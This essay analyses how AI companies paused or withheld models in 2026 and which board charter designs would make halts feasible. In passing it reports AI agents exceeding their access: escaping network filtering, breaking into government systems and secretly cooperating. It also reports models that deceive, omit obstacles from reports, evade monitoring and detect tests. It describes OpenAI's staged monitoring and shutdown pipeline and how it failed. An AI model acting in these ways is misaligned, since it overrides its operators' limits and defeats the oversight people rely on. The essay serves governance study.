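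In late September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. The result still suggests that OpenAI's tests had missed a danger.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced a rule for halting individual training runs and tests. Its monitoring works in stages:

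1. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each word or piece of a word.
2. They pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning.
3. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system picks up concerning activity.
4. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
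5. Unless the teams can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The burden of proof is therefore on those who want to continue, and doubt leads to a halt. The night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, managers treated silence on a conference call as agreement to proceed. OpenAI's rule also gives the decision to staff on duty, because no board could meet in half an hour.

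The rule can be worthwhile even if most pauses are unnecessary. Suppose the system raises 100 such alarms, five of them real, and staff can clear 80 of the 95 false ones in time. They pause the other 20 activities, 15 of them needlessly. If each pause does 1 unit of harm and each unchecked breach does 100, the pauses do 20 units of harm and prevent up to 500. But the rule cannot help when the monitor misses a breach, so Astra's ability to evade monitoring matters.

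On 20 September, an agent practising search tasks in a closed environment exploited a gap in the network filtering to reach a public chatbot, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's account of a report by OpenAI. The agent did this when it could not reach a search engine, and sent the chatbot at least 20 questions, including one asking for the capital of France.

The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand only after two and a half hours. If the 30-minute limit applied to this alert, they should have stopped the run within 45 minutes, so they were at least an hour and 45 minutes late. The agent did little harm, but a more dangerous one would have had the same extra time to act.

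Anthropic's equivalent tool depends less on people. According to Nolan, it blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit a test environment, ends the task and then alerts a human. Stopping the task first avoids waiting for a slow review, though it presumably interrupts harmless work more often.

### The September pause and the withheld model

OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September. Ifeng attributes the pause to the chatbot incident, while Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI made the decision hours after disclosing a review of several incidents from the summer. In one, agents had collected public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without instructions to do so.

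The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. It is not clear when training restarted. Such a condition is flexible enough to cover an unexpected problem, but outsiders cannot check whether the company has met it.

On 28 September OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of concerns its researchers had raised (AP, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. Jackson (2026) recounts in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was also more prone to deception than earlier models. A model that exceeds its instructions is more dangerous if it also misreports what it has done.

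The decision came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. But the loss was limited because OpenAI released two cheaper models from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. It also planned to reuse the withheld model's base while working on the failings.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the decision. It is unclear what the company changed to solve the problems with GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's safety results, which compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model it had released. GPT-6.2 scored about the same as GPT-6 on most tests of whether it behaved as intended. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring.

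GPT-6.1 had done worse than earlier models, so GPT-6.2's similar scores to GPT-6 suggest some improvement. But GPT-6.2 still had a weakness in reporting, which had also counted against GPT-6.1. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, so the company may have relied partly on controls around the model. The published comparison does not show how much the model itself improved, or whether OpenAI applied the same standard in November as in September.

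In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Keverenge (2026) reported that OpenAI had made last-minute improvements that some early reviewers missed. Those reviewers had complained about unproductive loops, unfinished tasks and confusing answers, so the changes may have had little to do with safety.

### No public sign of a board decision

No public evidence appears to show that OpenAI's board or its Safety and Security Committee made, reviewed or forced any of these halts. OpenAI's four main posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September mention neither body. AP's report on GPT-6.1 names researchers and the head of safety systems but no board member. The company's framework leaves release decisions to the chief executive or someone he designates, so Sam Altman probably made or approved the main decisions.

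This is only weak evidence that directors played no part. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so members could have pressed for a delay in private. Managers could also have acted because they expected the committee to object.

### Why the companies stopped

Thresholds written in advance may have worked as intended. The August finding about Astra supports this, since OpenAI acted within a day on evidence that the public had not seen. The other voluntary halts fit this explanation less well. Anthropic's policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview, and GPT-6.1 failed on deception and unauthorized behaviour, which are outside the three fields where OpenAI's framework sets capability thresholds. Companies can also rewrite their rules, as Anthropic did in February and OpenAI began to do in August.

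Perhaps managers stopped only when they already wanted to. They chose what to pause and the conditions for resuming, and Altman had publicly called for a slowdown. But withholding GPT-6.1 just before a major conference was inconvenient, which suggests it was more than a gesture. Managers may also have wanted to pause because their staff did. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. The threat of departures, which had helped reverse a board's decision in 2023, may have supported a halt in 2026.

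Public alarm is a third explanation. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed embarrassing incidents. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if needed. Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. But OpenAI suspended its riskiest research runs immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, and it told reporters that its later safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident alone. Alarm can also discourage a halt, because investors were responding badly to talk of unsafe models.

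It is hard to tell how much the companies were responding to public alarm and how much to what they had learned. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites a source who said the Hugging Face incident had changed how AI companies thought about building larger models safely. Managers who learn that their AI agents have been cooperating in secret have reason to stop even if nobody outside the company finds out.

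The reasons for halting probably differed by case. A written threshold mattered most for Astra in August, and security failures mattered most for the training pauses. The GPT-6.1 decision looks more like ordinary testing before a release. Management agreed to the halt in all the voluntary cases, so these cases are weak evidence of whether a threshold or a board could stop a model that management was determined to release.

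### Whether a company should make this decision

Jackson thought OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-6.1 but that no private company should make that decision. A developer has a financial incentive to release its best model, and competitors may take advantage of any delay. OpenAI had also repeatedly failed to contain its models. According to Ifeng, its agents broke into an Australian government system in June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and Australia did not find out until September. Jackson's objection is strong because much of the harm could fall on people outside the company.

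On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the executive order on the government's review of models calls that review voluntary.

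Anthropic could not end the June halt by revising its own safety policy, as a developer can end a voluntary pause. But the government had not published the details of its review process by mid-August, so outsiders could not judge whether it applied a consistent standard. A government may also want to move faster than a company does. Donald Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", days before OpenAI voluntarily withheld GPT-6.1.

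Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A rule that applied to every developer would also reduce the advantage rivals gain when one company halts.

A company can keep its power to stop a model even if the government also has a veto. If the company would stop 70% of dangerous models and a regulator would independently stop 50%, together they would stop 85% (1 − 0.3 × 0.5), but they would also stop more safe models. The gain would be smaller if the regulator relied on the company's test results.

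## Board designs that make stopping feasible

A board's charter, which sets out its powers and procedures, largely determines what it can do in an emergency. Most of the features below are much easier to adopt before a release is in dispute. Nobody has tested them systematically on AI companies' boards, so the case for them rests on other fields, simple models and a few recent halts.

One early proposal was a separate ethics board to advise or restrain the company. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) considered the choices a company would face in designing one, including whether the board should be able to veto or delay a release. They saw it as an extra layer of defence and thought its value would depend mostly on its members. Much of their advice also applies to a committee of directors.

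### Approval before each release

If a release goes ahead unless the board objects, it will also go ahead when the board meets too late or never hears about the model. A charter can reverse that default by barring the company from releasing a model until a majority of the committee approves it in writing. The rule needs to define "release" broadly enough to cover trials with outside users and major new abilities in existing models. Otherwise it would miss cases like Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India.

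The default also changes the effect of other rules. Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring too large a majority or quorum (the minimum number of members who must take part) can bias a board towards inaction, which means release under one default and delay under the other. Notice periods matter for the same reason. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, normally requires two days' notice even for a remote meeting, with an exception for imminent emergencies. Under such a rule, a board with 72 hours to decide could spend most of that time waiting to meet.

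Requiring the board's approval to proceed is workable, since launch polls and research ethics committees both start from "no", but this doesn't prove that it leads to better decisions. Its main drawback is the burden on directors, who may start signing without reading if they must approve every minor update. The charter should therefore limit the requirement to major releases.

A company's governing documents can give a committee of directors the power to halt a project. An outside ethics board can bind the company only by contract, and Schuett and colleagues point out that the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board would be contractual liability. A company that expects to earn billions from a model might ignore the board and pay the damages.

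### Triggers fixed before the results are known

People who see a worrying result shortly before a release can usually find a reason why it doesn't count. A trigger written in advance makes that harder. A charter might provide that if a model completes any attack on a list in any test run, its approval lapses until the committee votes again. Because one such run is enough, staff can't keep the approval by repeating a failed test until the model passes. The committee's adviser, not the project's managers, should judge whether the model has met the trigger.

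The charter also has to protect the triggers from revision. Anthropic and OpenAI both reopened their safety policies in 2026, when the rules had begun to affect their business. A company could require the committee's consent to any change and keep the existing rules for models already in testing.

Medical stopping boundaries and launch criteria are the best precedents for written thresholds, and OpenAI's August finding on Astra shows that an AI developer can act on one within a day. But thresholds cover only dangers that someone foresaw, and the problems that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra fell outside its thresholds.

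Long lists of triggers also produce false alarms. If a company has 20 independent triggers and each wrongly fires for 2% of safe models, 33% of safe models will set off at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰). A trigger should therefore suspend a release and start an inquiry, and the committee should decide whether to cancel.

### Test staff, a technical adviser and internal audit

Part-time directors who rely on management's briefing can't correct for what it leaves out. Schuett and colleagues note that a company might mislead an ethics board, intentionally or not, by withholding facts, delaying them, or hiding them in long documents. They recommend combining several sources and checking important information against each of them.

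A charter can give the committee a technical adviser whom only the committee can hire or dismiss, with a budget that management can't cut during the year. Testers would send any result that met a trigger to the adviser and their managers at the same time, and the adviser could speak to testers without a manager present. The best evidence for this arrangement is indirect and comes mainly from an experiment in Gujarat, where auditors reported more truthfully once factories no longer chose and paid them.

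The arrangement exposes sensitive material to more people, and executives may share less with directors if they feel watched. The committee may also depend too heavily on one person, as OpenAI's directors relied on Mira Murati's reports in 2023. Management should be able to answer the adviser in writing but not edit the advice.

An internal audit team checks whether the company's whole system of controls works, whereas an adviser helps with one release. The team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Such teams are common in listed companies, especially in finance. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that internal audit would give AI companies' directors a more accurate picture of risk and give whistleblowers someone to approach. He also acknowledged that it would slow work down, that senior managers could capture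 it, and that its quality would depend on the people doing it. He cited studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Those results may not carry over to AI, because a dangerous capability is harder to define than fraud.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares what an internal audit team might examine. Audits of a model's abilities give the most direct evidence, but they need scarce specialists, go out of date quickly and can delay a release. Audits of governance, such as whether anyone can override a release gate, need less specialized skill and stay valid for longer.

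By one estimate, major models come out about every 110 days, so roughly three would appear between annual audits. Auditors are therefore better placed to test the systems for halting a project during quiet periods than to judge a test result that arrives late. They could check that test results reach the adviser, or run the kind of drill that might have exposed the fault in the automatic shutdown that failed at OpenAI in September 2026.

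### A power to order a short hold

A director who is worried but outnumbered needs a milder power than a veto. The charter could let any two members put a release on hold for up to ten days by written notice, without a meeting. The notice would state the question they want answered and which result would change their minds. Only a majority could extend the hold, and only to obtain evidence that the notice had not covered. The same two members could not order another hold on the same model.

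Letting two members of a five-person board pause a project helps doubters speak up, as well as relieving deadline pressure. A doubter would have to persuade one colleague instead of two, and would be asking for time, which is easier to agree to than cancellation.

No published study appears to have tested the power to put a project on temporary hold on a company's board. The closest precedents are rules that let the chair of an ethics committee suspend a study until the full committee can meet. The earlier calculations on voting and delay also support this power, because a mistaken hold usually loses much less than a mistaken cancellation.

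Members could misuse the power to hold a release, for instance by timing a hold to do the most commercial damage. Requiring two signatures would reduce unnecessary holds. If each of five members would independently seek a hold on 5% of safe releases, letting any member act alone would delay 23% of them, while requiring two members would delay only about 2%. The argument for letting one member act alone is that only one may have heard the warning. A reasonable compromise would let one member hold a release for two days and two members hold it for ten.

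### Restricted access as a partial halt

A board that can only release or cancel will tend to release when the evidence is mixed. A charter can give the board intermediate options, such as use by the company's own staff, access for vetted outsiders, and general release with some abilities switched off. The board would name the step it was approving and would have to vote again before moving to the next one.

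Schuett and colleagues describe an early version called staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2. OpenAI published a smaller version first and planned to release larger ones only if no meaningful misuse appeared. Schuett and colleagues also discuss letting outsiders use a model through an online service rather than download it, so that the company can check users' identities and cut off their access. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra show that companies will accept such limits on valuable models.

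Restricting access works best against misuse by outsiders. It helps much less if the danger is what the model does on its own, because the company's staff may be using it every day. Gomez and colleagues note that outside assurance still largely misses the risks of internal use before release. Managers can also loosen restrictions without a decision to do so, by adding customers one at a time, so the approval should include a maximum number of users.

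### Tenure, pay and shares

Members who fear for their seats are less likely to vote against the chief executive. Some ethics boards have had little protection. Google closed its ethics advisory council a week after announcing it, amid protests over some of its members. At Axon, which makes police equipment, nine of the 11 ethics board members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first.

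Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member should require a special majority and a specific reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never a disagreement over a decision. They also suggest that a board is more independent if it appoints its own later members. These protections make it harder to remove someone who is lazy or wrong, which is a good reason for fixed terms of about three years.

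The charter also needs protection, since a company that can't dismiss the members might take away their powers instead. OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights over the company, according to Not For Private Gain. That is more than four times the length of the November 2023 crisis. The same agreements are weaker on independence, because the company's own board decides whether a director counts as independent.

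Pay affects a director's independence and effort. A director with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a halt cut the share price by 10%. A fixed fee would not change, so a charter can bar committee members from holding shares and set their fees in advance. Axon paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year and $5,000 for each meeting, which is too little to pay for a week's work on a disputed test. Meta's Oversight Board reportedly pays six-figure salaries, and Meta funds the board several years ahead through a trust, so the company can't easily punish a decision by withholding money.

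Rules against directors holding shares have a drawback, because directors without shares don't feel the losses from a mistaken halt. OpenAI's outside directors had no shares in 2023, and this did not help them resist pressure to reinstate Sam Altman as CEO. The equity of people outside the boardroom mattered more. A company can reduce such pressure by promising that a short halt will not cancel a planned sale of employees' shares, and by not tying executives' bonuses to release dates.

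### A plan for the hours after the decision

OpenAI's directors in 2023 had no detailed explanation for staff and no successor who was fully committed. A charter can require the committee to keep a written plan for a halt and rehearse it once a year. The plan would contain:

- a statement for staff that gives the reason for the halt, its end date and its effect on their shares;
- terms in contracts with investors and partners that allow a delay and stop a partner from releasing the model in the meantime;
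- the name of an executive who has agreed in writing to carry out a halt if the chief executive refuses; and
- an emergency successor, in case the chief executive resigns.

There is little evidence that preparing a plan for stopping in advance helps. Large American banks must keep plans for their own orderly failure, but few have had to use them. A plan may also leak and look like a plot against management. This is less likely if the chief executive helps write it, which is feasible for a plan to delay a product but hardly feasible for a plan to dismiss the chief executive.

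### Review by an outside body

A committee may be too close to the company to notice its own drift. The charter could require two kinds of decision to go to an outside reviewer within 30 days: a release approved over the adviser's objection, and a hold that management thinks was unjustified. As a related safeguard, Not For Private Gain suggests that the attorneys general require OpenAI's committee to record its reasons for important safety decisions when it makes them.

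METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the value and limits of outside review. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but outsiders still couldn't fully check its conclusions. Competition is no reason to redact such a report for the company's own directors, so the charter should entitle them to the full version.

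Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. Several evaluators are harder to pressure than one, but each adds to the risk of a leak. Outside review is also slow, so it will rarely change a decision due within days, but directors may behave differently if they expect someone to read their reasons later.

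### Seventy-two hours before a release

An invented case shows how these features work together. At noon on a Tuesday, 72 hours before a model's planned release, a test suggests that it can break into a well-defended computer network without help. It succeeded in one of six attempts, and earlier versions never had. A tester suspects that it used a password someone had accidentally left in the test files. A rival is due to launch a comparable model on Monday.

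Suppose a release goes ahead unless the company's five-member board votes to stop it, and the board relies on management's briefing. The result goes up through the project's managers, who repeat the test four times without a success. Thursday's briefing mentions it on page 30 as an anomaly under investigation. On a call that evening, the chief executive recommends going ahead and stresses the rival's launch. The chair asks whether anyone objects. One director would like to know more but has no evidence and would need two other votes to stop the release, so the model comes out on Friday.

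Now suppose the release requires a vote by the same five people, who have their own adviser and can order a ten-day hold. The adviser gets the result on Tuesday and finds that the four clean runs used far less computing power than the original six. Settling the password question will take eight days. On Wednesday two directors postpone the release by ten days and ask for 40 new attempts with the password removed. They state beforehand that they would vote against release if two or more attempts succeeded.

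Some rough figures show how much each feature contributes. Suppose management's briefing makes the result clear 60% of the time, and an adviser would do so 90% of the time. The directors hold a valid meeting before Friday 80% of the time. Each director who understands the result has a 70% chance of wanting to wait, independently of the others, and directors who don't know about the result never object. If the chance that enough informed directors want to wait is 84%, the board that must vote to stop does so about 40% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.84).

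| Rules | Chance that the model does not come out on Friday |
|---|---|
| Vote to stop, management's briefing | 40% |
| Adding only an adviser | 60% |
| Adding only a vote to release | 60% |
| Adding only a two-member hold, with no meeting needed | 58% |
| All three | 90% |

No single feature accounts for most of the benefit. Requiring a vote to release helps here only because a failed meeting then delays the release, and it would delay a harmless model just as often. The other two features would also delay many harmless models, because on Wednesday nobody knows whether the danger is real.

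Those delays can still be worthwhile. Suppose the benefit is 10 and the harm is 400, as before, waiting loses 3 because the rival launches first, and the new tests would find 80% of real dangers. By the earlier delay formula, waiting is better than releasing if the chance of real danger exceeds about 1%.

The board with more powers can still fail. Testers may not recognize the result as important, or the adviser may accept the password explanation too quickly. The new tests may also be less conclusive than directors hope. If the model fails all 40 attempts, its true success rate could still be about 7%, since a model with that rate would fail all 40 about one time in 20. One success in 40 would be worse for the directors, because it falls below their limit but doesn't rule out the danger. By then the rival's model will have been out for a week, and a majority tired of the dispute may vote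 to release.

Management could also bypass the board by calling Friday's launch a "preview" for selected customers. Even a hold that completely prevented release would leave the model running inside the company, where it could do damage or attract thieves. The board with fewer powers might do well under a candid chief executive who telephoned all five directors on Tuesday, but that design depends on one person's candour.

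### If rivals keep going

A halt prevents less harm if a rival is about to release something equally dangerous. Let f be the chance that the rival's model would do the same harm anyway. The company's release then adds an expected harm of only (1 − f)pL, so the board should stop when

p > B/((1 − f)L).

If the benefit and harm stay the same, the threshold is 2.5% when f is zero, 5% when f is one half and 25% when f is 0.9. The objection can therefore justify releasing a model that the board would otherwise stop, but only if the rival's model would do the same harm. Managers who want to proceed have a reason to exaggerate f, so the directors' adviser should check it. Jackson applies the objection to Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which he describes as trailing, and argues that they have huge incentives to push past safety concerns while a leader waits.

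Developers could lower f by stopping together. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause related work and notify the others, who would pause too. They would resume only after analysing the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, or a legal duty. Alaga and Schuett thought it promising but warned that an agreement among competitors might break antitrust law.

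OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles, contains a more drastic commitment. If a safety-conscious project with similar values comes close to building AGI first, the company promises to stop competing with it and start helping. The attorneys general required OpenAI to adopt the charter, but Not For Private Gain notes that this promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation and so isn't legally binding.

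*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. According to 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), OpenAI's score fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. Most of that fall came in 2026.

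Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and said these limits could loosen as safety methods improved. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, so the burden of proof would fall on those who wanted to proceed. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

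Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed shared measures, but argued that this one has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The measure reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, not the later reinforcement learning. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also worries that a limit would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the extra time to find better training methods. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 models had roughly the same score for predicting text, yet o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127.

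In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought a simple perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing AI development. As an example of how a developer might game it, they pointed out that a very capable model could do without the letter Z. Such a model would presumably score worse because it would predict ordinary text less well, but it would lose little real ability. They still considered the limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because perplexity is at least a concrete number.

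Kaplan's objection is strong against using perplexity alone, but a board could still use it as one of several triggers, asking for a second look whenever a model's score fell below an agreed level. The larger gap is verification. OpenAI said it increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers hold to the same standards, and that its September pause hurt its competitive position. 新智元 reported that, on the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposal, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. A company can evidently accept a delay of that length without a binding agreement, but longer ones would be harder to sustain. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* expresses doubt that all the leading developers will easily agree on how to slow down together.

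### Whether boards know enough, and whether their decisions last

Few directors can judge for themselves whether a model could attack a power grid. An adviser helps, but directors who can't evaluate the advice may leave the decision to the adviser. This matters less for a short hold, because directors need only decide whether a serious question is open and whether ten days could settle it. Cancelling a project requires more knowledge, so at least one or two members should be able to read the test results themselves. Schuett and colleagues think it is hard to find qualified people willing to serve full-time, because few have the right expertise and those who do usually have other commitments.

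Making holds easy to place will also produce false alarms. If the company releases a major model every 110 days and the board delays every one by ten days, the schedule slows by about 9%, assuming staff don't use the time for anything else. Most companies can tolerate that. Executives' response to the delays may do more damage. They may launch more products as "updates", or bring the board in so late that any hold looks unreasonable. The charter can require a first briefing at least two weeks before release, and auditors can look for launches that should have gone to the committee. If nearly all holds prove needless, the board should require more signatures or narrow its triggers.

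Investors and staff can still reverse a board's decision, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. A ten-day hold gives them little reason to do so, especially if they know when it will end and keep their shares. They have more reason to reverse a halt of several months, and a prepared plan might delay them by only a few weeks. None of these designs can restrain a founder who controls most of the votes and is willing to replace the directors, as Mark Zuckerberg could at Meta.

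### Whether only governments can do this

Jackson would take such decisions away from private companies and have governments judge whether each model is safe enough to release. OpenAI has similarly called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and Altman and Pachocki have proposed an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder.

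The objection is right that only a rule covering every developer is likely to sustain a long halt, but it is less convincing about the first few days. In the 72-hour case, the only people who know about the late test on Tuesday work for the company. A regulator could act on the test only if someone reported it, and a committee with its own adviser is one of the few bodies likely to learn of it in time. The committee's charter could require it to notify the regulator whenever it orders a hold. Schuett and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an ethics board might coordinate the response to a dangerous test result, including contacting the government and arranging a pause with other developers.

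Governments could also make some of these designs compulsory. A law might require approval by independent directors before each major release, a technical adviser whom management can't dismiss, and a record of the reasons for each decision. Because the law would apply to every developer, no company would fall behind its rivals by adopting a slower procedure. Legislators would not need to decide in advance which capabilities are too dangerous. However, a board could meet all the requirements and still approve every release.
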